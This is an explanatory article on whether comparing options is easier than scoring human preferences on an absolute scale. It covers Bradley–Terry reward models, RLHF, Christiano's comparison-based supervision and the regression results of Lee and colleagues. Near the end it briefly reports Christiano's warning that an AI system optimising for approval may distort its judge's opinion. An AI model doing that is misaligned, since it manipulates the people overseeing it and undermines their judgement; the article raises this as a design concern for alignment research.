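# Whether comparing candidate options is easier than predicting absolute human preferences

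## What it means to compare options and to predict preferences on an absolute scale

Preference prediction means working out, from what people say and do, which outcomes they would want. An AI system that acts for a person depends on it. The system could estimate how good every outcome would be for that person on a single scale, or only which of the available options the person would prefer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether comparing is easier and whether a system that could only compare would choose well.

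An assistant booking a week's holiday for someone might find three trips she can afford: a flight to Lisbon, a night train to Vienna, and a cottage on the coast two hours away by car. The assistant is a *planner*, a system that chooses among possible actions or plans on a person's behalf. The three trips are its *candidates*, the options it chooses from.

Suppose the assistant scores each trip from 0 to 100. Each score is an *absolute judgement*, a judgement of one option alone. Before it can give Lisbon a 72, the assistant has to decide what 0 and 100 stand for, perhaps a ruined week and the best week of her life. It then has to estimate how much she would enjoy the city, how much sleep she would lose to the early flight, how tired she will be by October and how much she is worrying about money, and combine these estimates into one number. A 72 for Lisbon should also mean the same as the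 72 it gave to a weekend away in March, or the numbers do not form a scale.

The assistant needs to know much less to pick the best trip. A *comparative judgement* is a judgement of which of two or more options is better, so anything that affects all three trips equally doesn't change it. Suppose the assistant scores the trips 72, 65 and 40, but doesn't know that she is worried about money, which takes 20 points off any holiday. The right scores are 52, 45 and 20, but the order is the same, so the assistant still books the right trip. This shift is a *context offset*, which raises or lowers the scores of all options in one situation equally. The assistant still needs to know many things that affect the trips differently, for example that she sleeps badly on trains, which counts only against Vienna. If her preferences are not circular, it can find the best trip in two comparisons, first Lisbon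 against Vienna and then the winner against the cottage. A *comparator* is a learned model that takes two options and predicts which one a person would prefer.

### Order, distance and level

Comparing the three trips yields *ordinal information*, which is the order of the options without the distances between them. If she prefers Lisbon to Vienna and Vienna to the cottage, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, numbers can represent a person's preferences in this way if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that she can rank any pair, ties included. Transitive means that if she likes Lisbon at least as much as Vienna, and Vienna at least as much as the cottage, then she likes Lisbon at least as much as the cottage.

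An order is enough to choose among trips that will certainly go as planned. It breaks down when the assistant starts averaging. Suppose that on some ordinal scale the cottage rates 4 in sunshine and 2 in rain, while Lisbon rates 5 if the plane leaves and 0 if a strike grounds it, all at even odds. The averages are 3 for the cottage and 2.5 for Lisbon. But an ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, so a 10 can replace the 5, and now Lisbon wins by 5 to 3. Nothing about her preferences among the four outcomes has changed. (The arithmetic is the encyclopedia's, which uses it to show that averages of ordinal numbers mean nothing.)

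*Cardinal information* includes the distances between options as well as their order. The standard way to obtain it, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. She chooses between Vienna for certain and a lottery that gives her Lisbon with some probability and the cottage otherwise, and we vary the probability until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Lisbon is three in four, Vienna lies three quarters of the way up from the cottage to Lisbon, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. This works only if she values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, which real people may not do. Still, every answer she gives is a comparison, so the contrast between ordinal and cardinal information differs from the contrast between comparative and absolute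 judgement, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

The lottery method cannot establish how much someone likes an option in absolute terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no such thing as the absolute utility of an option without further assumptions. Two travellers could agree on every comparison, including those between lotteries, even if one would love to visit Lisbon and the other thinks it is only the least bad choice. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that establishing absolute utility would require an argument for something like a privileged option that counts as zero.

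A score out of 100 has a bottom and a top, but whether it measures preferences on an absolute scale depends on the people who give the scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out that raters bring their own biases to a numerical scale, that these biases can drift over time, and that some raters are habitually generous and others stingy. One friend may give a trip to Lisbon 72 and another may give it 55, even though they like it equally.

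### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of the work on learning from comparisons in AI rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and makes the chance that a person prefers one option to another depend on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If Lisbon scores 2, Vienna 1 and the cottage -0.5, then Lisbon leads Vienna by 1, and the model predicts that she would pick Lisbon over Vienna with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73. Lisbon leads the cottage by 2.5, which gives a probability of about 0.92.

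Adding 10 to every score gives Lisbon 12 and Vienna 11, but the gap is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. The same holds for any constant c, because (r(A) + c) - (r(B) + c) = r(A) - r(B). Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in scores matter. A context offset therefore doesn't change the model's predictions, and no number of choices among these three trips could show whether she would love all of them or dread all of them.

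Doubling the scores widens the gap between Lisbon and Vienna from 1 to 2 and raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The size of a gap therefore matters, and the model infers it from how consistently people choose: 73 choices out of 100 imply a gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that consistency is a poor gauge of importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both pairs gaps of about the same size. Our traveller would almost always choose a Lisbon trip with a free coffee over the same trip without it, and also over a Lisbon trip on which she falls seriously ill. The assistant could not tell from her choice frequencies alone which of these it should work harder to get right.

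Developers mostly use the model in reverse, to infer scores from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and record which one a person chose. A neural network scores both answers, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice. The penalty depends on the scores only through their difference. If the network gives Lisbon a 0.73 chance against Vienna, the penalty is about 0.31 if she chooses Lisbon and about 1.31 if she chooses Vienna.

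*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses that the usual comparator passes both options through a single network. The comparator therefore gives each option a score, on a scale with an arbitrary zero, and compares the scores. It cannot represent preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

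Comparison data can also leave some gaps between scores undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that, for a fixed set of items, the scores are determined up to one added constant only if the comparisons link all the items, so that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Suppose the assistant's records compare flights only with flights and cottages only with cottages. Each group's scores can then be shifted by a separate constant, so they can't show whether to book a flight or a cottage. Networks that score options by their features reduce this problem, because what they learn about one option carries over to similar ones, but *ResponseRank* still counts a comparison as meaningful only where similar comparisons in training connect the items or their features.

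### Three claims in the word "easier"

Someone who says that comparing is easier may mean something about people, about models or about planners.

The claim about people is that they compare options more reliably than they score them, where *reliability* is how far repeated judgements agree, whether one judge makes them or several. Someone who scores Lisbon at 72 and Vienna at 65 as holiday destinations has also ranked them. Those scores would make a direct comparison unnecessary if people compared options by privately scoring each one and subtracting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) identifies the assumption behind this account, that both kinds of answer have the same random error, and rejects it on the evidence of experiments. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues asked some people to estimate the distances between pairs of cities and asked others only which of two distances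 was longer. The direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, while comparisons derived from the numerical estimates were wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because distances have a true answer and holiday preferences don't, the size of that gap is little guide to how the two methods would differ for preferences, but the experiment does show that sorting people's scores can be a bad substitute for asking them to compare.

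Another claim is that a model learns to predict comparisons more accurately than scores. Whether it does depends on how much information each answer carries as well as how consistent the answers are. A comparison has two possible answers, whereas a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, so a developer with a fixed number of answers may learn less from comparisons even if they are more consistent. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give better estimates when their error is low enough, and that scores do otherwise.

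The claim about planners is that they need only a ranking of the options to make a decision. It does not cover how the ranking is produced.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The traveller might always choose Lisbon over Vienna because of a quarrel with a cousin in Vienna. If the quarrel appears nowhere in the assistant's data, her choices are reliable but the model can only guess them. Alternatively, her choices and those of thousands of similar travellers might waver from week to week, while a model trained on all of them learns quite well which trip is chosen more often. She and the model might also both be excellent at comparing trips, but the assistant might have to make a decision that those comparisons don't cover, such as whether to spend her last 400 euros on a better hotel or on a dentist. And if the assistant only has to book one of three trips whose outcomes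 are certain, a ranking is enough, even if no person or model can supply it. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak support for the other two, though writers on the subject often move from one to the next without saying so.

### Where the positions part

One position is that comparison is enough. After finding it hard to rate an action in isolation, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a planner could learn which of two options a person would prefer and choose on that basis.

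A rival position is that planners also need absolute values, because they must sometimes judge whether the best candidate is good enough to act on, or weigh a gain in one situation against a loss in another. These are separate demands. Whitfill and Slocum argue that an order cannot settle trade-offs between situations, and they propose asking people how much they would pay to get one answer instead of another. This measures the distance between two options without judging either alone. Their argument therefore supports using cardinal information, but leaves open whether a planner also needs an absolute level for each option. A defender of comparison can reply that the assistant need only add "stay at home" to its list of trips to find out whether she should travel at all.

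The remaining position is that comparison only moves the prediction problem to another step. To say that she would prefer Lisbon, a judge has to foresee how Lisbon and Vienna would each turn out for her, which may be most of the work of scoring them. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject describes the Bradley–Terry model as taking in pairwise comparisons and putting out a scalar reward. The position implies that producing this scalar was always the hard part. Someone also had to think of the three trips before they could be compared.

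Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments can test. One is whether people are more reliable when comparing pairs than when rating single options, even if the options are as complicated as a week of someone's life. Another is whether machines that learn from those comparisons, or are used in place of people, keep the advantage. A third is *validity*, how well a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. She may pick Lisbon every time and still come home wishing she had taken the cottage. Preferences may also be *intransitive*. If she prefers Lisbon to Vienna, Vienna to the cottage and the cottage to Lisbon, the list has no best trip for the assistant to find. The source of the candidates matters to all three positions, since a comparator can do no better than the best trip on its list.

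## The case that a planner needs only to compare its options

Christiano made the case for comparison in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a short essay first published on Medium in the mid-2010s. It was part of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a series of about forty posts on designing safe AI systems.

In the essay he imagines supervising an AI system by rating its actions. Each action a gets a rating V(a) between 0 and 1, which he finds very hard to choose because how good an action seems to him depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Suppose an assistant books a flight to Lisbon for 300 euros. If it can search only one airline and that was the cheapest seat, it did well and perhaps deserves 0.9. If it can search every airline and missed a seat for 90 euros, the same booking deserves much less. The rater has to know the assistant's abilities before she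 can rate anything, and her old ratings go out of date when the assistant improves. She doesn't need to know those abilities to judge that a 90-euro seat is better than a 300-euro seat on a similar flight.

Christiano therefore proposes a function C(a, a′) that takes two actions and returns a number between -1 and 1. The number is positive if the first action is better, negative if the second is better, and further from zero the bigger the difference. Swapping the two actions should only flip the sign. Real judges may break this rule, for instance by favouring whatever they see first, but this is easy to correct by taking half the difference between their answers in the two orders. If a judge gives 0.6 when Lisbon comes before Vienna and -0.2 when they swap places, Lisbon's corrected lead is 0.4. Christiano suggests that reviewers might find it easiest to answer only 1 or -1, perhaps with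 0 for a tie, and he thinks such answers would do for most of his purposes.

### Searching with comparisons

A planner with three trips on its list can use C directly. Christiano claims more broadly that comparisons are enough for most of the methods developers use to improve a system. One of these is evolutionary search, which keeps a population of variants and lets the fittest ones reproduce. A variant's fitness can be its average result against other members of the population. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1, an itinerary that beats three of its four rivals and loses to the other has a fitness of (3 - 1)/4 = 0.5. Its fitness will fall as the rest of the population improves, but the search depends only on which variants are fitter now.

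Gradient ascent changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises some quantity fastest. Here the model produces two actions independently, a and a′, and the quantity is the expected value of C(a, a′). Because both actions come from the same model and swapping them flips the sign of C, the expected value is always zero, and no change to the model could raise it. Christiano therefore holds a′ fixed and differentiates only with respect to a. Each step then makes the model's actions better against the ones it currently produces. If C(a, a′) is V(a) - V(a′) for some score V, the term V(a′) drops out of the derivative, and the step is the same as it would be for maximising V. Comparisons that form a cycle don't correspond to any score. Christiano says that for those, the methods lead to the minimax equilibrium if they converge at all. This equilibrium is a choice,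 possibly random, that no other option beats on average.

Christiano thinks it would be difficult to get the same results from scores by spreading them over the whole scale, so that any two importantly different actions get clearly different numbers. The ratings would have to be sensitive, since a system has no incentive to make a small improvement that leaves its score unchanged, but also extremely consistent with each other, and these requirements conflict. A rater who rounds to the nearest tenth will usually give the same itinerary the same score, but that score won't change when the itinerary loses a tedious hour at the airport. If she uses three decimal places, the score may change, but she is unlikely to give the same itinerary 0.724 twice. Suppose the shorter wait should raise her score by 0.01, and her ratings of any one itinerary vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05.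 She would have to rate each version about 200 times before the gap between the averages was twice its standard error. If she looks at both itineraries together, she can see that they are identical apart from the wait.

Christiano also considers giving the rater more help. With unlimited time, she could list everything the system might have done and inspect it to work out its abilities, but actual raters don't have that much time. Alternatively, a critic could answer each action with a counterproposal, and the rater could adjust her score according to how good the counterproposal was. He had used this arrangement in earlier designs and regards comparison as a simpler version of it, because the same learning system can propose both actions without anyone training a separate critic.

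He thought the most important application was learning from human feedback, where another system trains on a comparator's predictions. He expected comparisons to help most early in training, when nearly all the outputs are bad. A rater might score them all close to zero but could still say which of two was better. Christiano and five colleagues tried the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where about an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours that would be hard to specify by hand. Other researchers had been training systems on people's ratings or rankings since at least 2011.

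### Why shared errors cancel

The argument so far rests largely on how comparing feels to one person, but there is also a statistical reason to expect it to be easier. A planner that picks the best option on its list uses only the differences between scores, so an offset that the context adds to every score doesn't change its choice. The loss from a mistake is also a difference. If Vienna is really 3 points better than Lisbon, a traveller booked into Lisbon loses 3 points, whether the week in Vienna would have been wonderful or merely bearable.

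How much it helps to need only differences depends on how much of the error the two estimates share. Suppose each estimate has an error with variance s², and the correlation between the errors is c. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

Var(difference) = s² + s² - 2cs² = 2s²(1 - c)

Suppose s is 10 points and Lisbon is truly better by 5. If the errors are independent (c = 0), the estimated gap has a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14, nearly three times the true gap. With normally distributed errors, the planner wrongly picks Vienna about 36% of the time. At c = 0.9, the variance falls to 20 and the standard deviation to about 4.5, and the planner picks Vienna about 13% of the time. The estimate for each trip still has a standard error of 10 points.

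The correlation would be 0.9 if nine tenths of the error variance came from something common to both trips, such as how tired she will be, and one tenth from things specific to each, such as the weather in Lisbon. Subtracting one value from the other cancels the common error, but the variances of the specific errors add up. The error variance of the difference is 2s²(1 - c), which is smaller than the variance of either value, s², only when c is greater than 1/2.

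The correlation can also be negative. If the assistant is unsure whether she would rather see a city or be by the sea, then when it rates Lisbon too high, it also rates the cottage too low. At c = -0.5, the standard deviation of the gap is about 17 points. So whether differences are easier to predict than values depends on the planner's options, and the claim that they are is most plausible when the options are similar.

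A planner can get the same benefit without a comparative judgement by scoring the trips separately and subtracting, as long as the same error enters both scores. In practice the errors often differ, for example if she rates Lisbon on a good day and Vienna on a bad one, or if two friends with different standards rate one trip each. Judging the trips together helps keep the errors the same, so that they cancel.

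### Learning from scores or from their differences

Context offsets cause more trouble when a model is trained on scores that people gave in many situations. Suppose the traveller normally rates cottages 65 and cities 60. In a relaxed month she rates everything 20 points higher, and in an anxious month 20 points lower. In the relaxed month she rates three city trips at 80 and one cottage at 85. In the anxious month, when she can afford less, she rates one city trip at 40 and three cottages at 45. City trips average 70 and cottages average 55. A model given only the type of trip would predict that she rates cities 15 points higher than cottages, although in both months she rated cottages 5 points higher.

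Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this problem in general. They write the average score of an action a in a context x as the sum of two parts:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

The part f depends on the action, and they assume that at least one of the models available to the developer can represent it. The other part, b, is a context offset that can vary between contexts in any way, including ways that none of the models can represent.

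They then compare two ways of fitting a model to the same numerical scores. Value regression picks the model whose predictions have the smallest average squared error against the scores. Value-difference regression takes pairs of actions from the same context and picks the model whose predicted differences have the smallest average squared error against the score differences. The offset b(x) cancels in each difference because it is added to both scores.

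In the holiday example, value regression would wrongly learn to prefer cities, while value-difference regression would correctly learn to prefer cottages. But both methods start from scores, and the differences between scores are cardinal information. The theory covers how a developer should use existing scores, a narrower question than whether to ask people for scores or for comparisons.

For a finite set of possible models, Lee and colleagues prove upper limits on the average squared error in the predicted gaps between actions. Leaving out constant factors, except for the 2 before ε, the limits are:

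Value regression: 2ε + L × [(F² + FR)/n + σ²/(nm)]

Value-difference regression: L × [F²/n + (σ² + FR)/(nm)]

Here n is the number of contexts, m is the number of scored actions in each, σ² is a cap on the variance of the noise in a score, F is the largest value any of the models can predict, and R is a cap on the size of the scores. L grows slowly with the number of models and with the confidence required. The important term is ε, the best available model's average squared error in predicting the full scores, offset included. More data doesn't reduce it, and it appears only in the limit for value regression. Differencing also reduces the effect of the term FR, which can be large if offsets make the scores much bigger than the gaps between actions. With 200 contexts and 8 actions in each, value regression divides that term by 200 and value-difference regression divides it by 1,600. Both limits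 include the term F²/n, because scoring more actions in the same contexts does little to improve a model's predictions in new ones.

Either upper limit may be loose, so the method with the lower one isn't necessarily better. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case where value regression keeps choosing badly no matter how many contexts it is given. In the same case, with at least two actions per context, the chance that value-difference regression makes any mistake that loses value shrinks exponentially as the number of contexts grows.

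The advantage is less clear for linear models, which multiply each feature of an option by a weight and add up the results. Absolute levels can carry information that is lost when only differences are used. If the traveller's mood were steady and she rated only city trips in May, at 60, and only cottages in June, at 65, value regression would learn that she prefers cottages by 5 points. But value-difference regression compares options only within the same month, so it would learn nothing about her preference between cities and cottages.

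One of Lee and colleagues' examples has a single context and two actions. The common action has a feature equal to 1 and the rare one has a feature equal to 2, so there is one weight to learn and every score gives information about it. A difference gives information only if the pair contains both actions. If the rare action turns up 1% of the time, only about 2% of random pairs contain both. In another example, a rare context has its own feature, which makes learning harder for value regression but doesn't affect value-difference regression. So neither method is better for all linear models. Differencing removes the bias that offsets cause, but it can make the estimates noisier.

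### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that let them vary the size of the offset and the supply of useful comparisons separately. The eight possible actions are the corners of a cube, and an action's value depends on the context and on which of two opposite faces of the cube it lies on. In each context, most of the training data come from one face, and data from the opposite face appear with probability δ. The offset has a typical size of β, and the true values have a typical size of 1. The researchers trained each model on 200 contexts with 8 noisy scores each, let it choose actions in 10,000 new contexts, and measured its regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best action. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of value-difference regression, so a negative number means value regression had lower regret.

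| Chance of data from the opposite face (δ) | No offset (β = 0) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.8390 | -0.8330 | -0.8154 | -0.5686 |
| 0.02 | -0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 0.10 | -0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.1978 |
| 0.50 | -0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

With no offset, value regression did better than value-difference regression at every δ, but only slightly when the data included the opposite face. At δ = 0.02, an offset half the typical size of the true values turned value regression's lead of 0.004 into a deficit nearly five times as large. In the top row, where the data never include the opposite face, value-difference regression cannot learn which face is better, and it did much worse than value regression even when the offset was large. In the bottom row, the offset hardly mattered because both faces were equally common in every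 context, so value regression had no basis for attributing the offset to either face.

These results suggest that differencing is a low-risk safeguard for anyone whose data contain at least a few relevant comparisons. However, the simulation favors differencing, because the researchers built the offset to distort the one feature on which the choice depended. They also tried mixing the two methods, setting the proportions by how well each mixture predicted differences in contexts held back from training. The mixture performed nearly as well as the better method throughout the grid except at δ = 0, where the held-back contexts, like the training data, contained no useful differences.

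In a test on language models, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 answers from a small Llama model. They took the answers' scores from three existing reward models, which are networks trained to rate answers, and fitted linear models to 800 of the prompts. On each of the other 200 prompts, each fitted model picked the answer it rated highest. With at least 64 scored answers per training prompt, value-difference regression had lower regret for all three sources of scores. At 512 answers, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. However, few developers could afford 64 human ratings for each prompt, and the experiment can't show that offsets caused the improvement.

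Their remaining experiment comes closer to Christiano's proposal, because the comparison method learned only which of two steps in a mathematical argument had scored higher, not by how much. The trained models then guided a search for solutions to 100 competition problems. With linear models, the search solved 16 problems using comparisons and 15 using scores. With small neural networks, it solved 13 and 10 respectively. Each method had only one search run, and gaps of one and three problems are too small to favour either.

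### A fixed list, one context and an informed judge

The argument works best for a planner that already has its list of options. Christiano's rater found scoring hard because she had to know what else the system could have done. She can compare options without knowing this, but the comparison won't show her whether the system missed a better one. If the assistant offers her two seats at 300 euros each and has missed one at 90 euros, she can pick the better of the two without learning that both were poor.

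The options must also belong to the same context, or the offset doesn't cancel. In the earlier example, the traveller gave a city trip 80 in her relaxed month and a cottage 45 in her anxious one. That 35-point difference is 40 points of mood minus her 5-point preference for the cottage. Even within one context, an influence cancels only if it affects every option equally. Worry about money might take 20 points off the flight to Lisbon but only 5 off a cheap night train to Vienna. Scores of 72 and 65 then become 52 and 60, and the order reverses. Lee and colleagues assume that the offset is the same for every action in a context, and they leave the question of whether this holds for language models to future work.

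The judge also has to know what matters to the choice. In *Abstract approval-direction*, another post from the same series, Christiano argues that this is a modest requirement compared with judging whole futures, which might take more knowledge and wisdom than humanity has. To guide a system's choice of action, the judge needs to know everything the system knows, but nothing more. In his example, a system chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The judge only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the system's evidence and the time it has to think. She can do this without knowing where the diamond is.

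If she has less evidence than the system, her approval can lead it to choose the wrong box. Christiano proposes having AI systems help people decide which actions they approve of. He leaves open whether a limited process, such as a week of work between people and existing AI systems, would inform them well enough. He also warns that when a system optimises its actions for approval, merely looking at those actions may distort the judge's opinion. Comparing options side by side doesn't remove either problem. If the assistant knows that the flat in Lisbon is next to a building site but the traveller doesn't, her error affects only her view of Lisbon, so comparing it with Vienna doesn't reduce the error.

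## The case that a planner also needs absolute values

A ranking of the three trips doesn't show whether any of them is worth taking, or whether a guaranteed week in Vienna is better than a gamble on Lisbon. It also doesn't show whether the choice matters enough to interrupt the traveller at work, or how to weigh her wishes against those of friends coming with her. Critics of the comparison-only view conclude that a planner also needs absolute values. Defenders reply that the planner can answer each of these questions with another comparison, though this works better for some questions than for others.

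### When every option is bad

Suppose the traveller catches flu two days before she leaves. All three trips would now be miserable, but she would still rather be ill in a Lisbon hotel than on a night train, so an assistant that only ranks the trips sends her to Lisbon. More comparison data wouldn't help, because a reward model's training penalty depends only on the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the penalty therefore doesn't show whether any answer is good.

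Comparisons can show whether an option is acceptable if "stay at home" is also on the list. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) does this for language models by adding an outside option to the comparisons and scoring every answer relative to it. If p is the chance that a person chooses an answer over the outside option, the answer's score is ln(p/(1 - p)). A positive score means the answer is acceptable, and a negative score means it isn't.

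In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, Lisbon scored 2, Vienna 1 and the cottage -0.5. If staying at home scores 0 while she is well, she would choose Lisbon over staying at home 88% of the time, Vienna 73% and the cottage 38%, so the assistant should book Lisbon. If flu lowers every trip's score by 3 relative to staying at home, the figures fall to 27%, 12% and 3%, and the assistant should cancel. Her choices among the three trips are the same in both cases.

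*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) likewise models a rating as a comparison between an item and a threshold that all ratings share. But a comparison with a threshold means the same thing in two situations only if the threshold is the same in both. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, the threshold deliberately changes with the prompt, because the value of the outside option does. That is correct for deciding whether to act. If her boiler breaks and her flat is freezing, staying at home gets worse, and a mediocre trip may be worth taking. But a trip scoring +1 that week may be a much worse week than a trip scoring +1 in June. If she wants a warning whenever all her options are terrible, including staying at home, the assistant needs a reference point that doesn't change with her circumstances, such as an ordinary week last year.

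A threshold that exists only in the judge's head may be even less stable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes between the answers of two language models, where voters could also declare a tie or choose "both are bad". It treats a "both are bad" vote, 17.0% of all votes, as a sign that neither answer met the voter's threshold. The share of these votes rose, and the paper attributes to the voters whatever part of the rise it can't explain by changes in the prompts, models or interface. Because this argument works by elimination, the unexplained part may include causes that nobody measured. The argument also can't by itself show whether existing voters became pickier or picky voters joined later. Either would be a problem for a planner that learned what counts as acceptable from old votes.

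### Choosing between a safe option and a gamble

Suppose a strike gives the flight to Lisbon an even chance of being cancelled, in which case the traveller will have to spend the week at the cottage. Her alternative is the train to Vienna, which will certainly run. She likes Lisbon best and the cottage least, so let Lisbon be worth 1 and the cottage 0. Booking the flight is worth 0.5 on average, so she should take the train if Vienna is worth 0.9 and book the flight if Vienna is worth 0.1. In either case, the wrong choice would leave her worse off by 0.4 on average. She ranks the three trips in the same order in both cases, so the assistant can't work out which booking to make from the ranking alone.

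A defender of comparison can reply that the assistant should compare the bookings themselves, by judging whether she prefers the train to Vienna or the risky flight. Christiano's proposal already does this, since it compares actions, whose results are usually uncertain. The reply is sound, but there are far more possible gambles than outcomes, too many to ask her about them all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which her answers about a few gambles determine her preferences among the rest.

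The theorem has four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, now apply to gambles as well as to guaranteed outcomes. Continuity requires that if she ranks Lisbon above Vienna and Vienna above the cottage, some gamble between Lisbon and the cottage is exactly as good to her as Vienna. Independence requires that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

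The lottery method described earlier gives Vienna a value, say 0.9 if she finds it as good as a 90% chance of Lisbon. The axioms extend that answer to gambles the assistant never asked her about. Suppose another ticket gives her an even chance of Vienna or the cottage. By independence, the assistant can replace Vienna with a 90% chance of Lisbon without changing how much she likes the ticket. The ticket is then as good as a 45% chance of Lisbon, so she should choose the even gamble on Lisbon instead. The same substitution reduces any gamble to a single chance of Lisbon, equal to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Comparisons alone can therefore produce a cardinal scale, though one with an arbitrary zero.

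People often violate these axioms. Suppose someone prefers a certain trip to Vienna to an 80% chance of Lisbon, but prefers a 20% chance of Lisbon to a 25% chance of Vienna, with the cottage as the outcome otherwise. The second pair is the first pair with only a one-in-four chance of getting either option, so the independence axiom requires her to favor the same city in both. Instead, on a scale where the cottage is 0 and Lisbon is 1, her first choice puts Vienna above 0.8 and her second puts it below. The economist Maurice Allais described choices like these in 1953, and they are common enough that a scale built from one set of gambles can't be relied on to predict choices in another.

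Completeness can also fail, because she may be torn between seeing her sister in Vienna and getting some sun in Lisbon, and unable to say which she prefers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows that the usual models, which give each option a score and compare the scores with some noise, are a special case of a broader model of choice. Those models allow for neither indifference nor conflict. If the assistant forces her to choose, her divided answers will look like those of someone who hardly cares where she goes, even though she may care a great deal.

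If she breaks the axioms, the assistant can still ask her about the gamble she faces, but it can't justifiably infer her answer from her choices about other gambles. That is a serious problem for a planner that faces new gambles every day.

### How much a decision matters

The difference in value between two options also determines how much effort a decision deserves. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that she prefers Lisbon to Vienna, and that interrupting her to ask would leave her 1 point worse off. If it books Lisbon without asking, it has a 40% chance of choosing the worse trip. If the trips differ by 2 points, the expected loss is 0.8, so it should book. If they differ by 30 points, the expected loss is 12, so it should ask or spend another hour looking for information, even though its ranking and its confidence in that ranking are the same.

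A comparator could choose between "book Lisbon now" and "check with her first", but the correct choice depends on whether a mistake would lose her 2 points or 30. The comparator would therefore need cardinal information even though it outputs only a choice.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar point about training. Suppose one language model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question of style. Two developers agree on which answer to each question is better, but they want different models because they disagree about which question matters more. Their comparisons of answers are identical, so any method that learns only from those comparisons recommends the same model to both, and one developer gets the wrong model. Comparing the two models as wholes would show which one each developer prefers, but Whitfill and Slocum note that this could take a person weeks.

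Their alternative is to ask how much people would pay for one answer instead of another. In a small test, they took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say directly which model they preferred. Training on these amounts favoured a model the person liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods favoured different models, the figures were 92% and 33%.

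In full-scale training, the method that used the amounts people said they would pay produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, about as often as the method that didn't (51.1%). When each case was weighted by the stated amount, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On matters of style, the model trained on the amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. The method is meant to make this trade, giving up small improvements to get large ones. But nobody paid, so the experiment is better evidence that the stated amounts contain useful information than that they are accurate.

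The payments don't measure how good any answer is on its own, and Whitfill and Slocum's mathematics implies that they don't have to. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of scores represent the same preferences over models if one can be turned into the other by multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant, which may be different for each prompt. So a planner that weighs one situation against another needs a common unit but not a common zero. To decide whether the traveller's last 400 euros should go on a better hotel or a dentist, the assistant has to know how much each would improve her life, but it doesn't need a score for her life as a whole. The argument from stakes therefore strongly supports the need for cardinal information but only weakly supports the need for absolute judgements.

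### Choosing for several people

Ten friends vote on whether to go to Lisbon or Vienna. Nine prefer Lisbon by 1 point each. The tenth has a bad knee and dreads Lisbon's hills, so she prefers Vienna by 50. Lisbon wins nine to one, but leaves the group 41 points worse off in total. If she preferred Vienna by only 5 points, the vote would be the same, but Lisbon would leave the group 4 points better off.

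The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that gives a reason to care about total utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states a version that assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's do too. It also assumes that the group's preferences treat everyone symmetrically, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. The only way to meet all these conditions is to add up the individual utilities.

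Adding up preferences across people requires a common unit, which is where comparisons are weakest. The tenth friend's choices among gambles can show that she cares 50 times as much about avoiding Lisbon's hills as about getting a window seat, but not whether one of her points equals one of anyone else's. Scores out of 100 have the same problem, because some raters are more generous than others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally spread out. A planner has to add an assumption like this whether it collects comparisons or scores.

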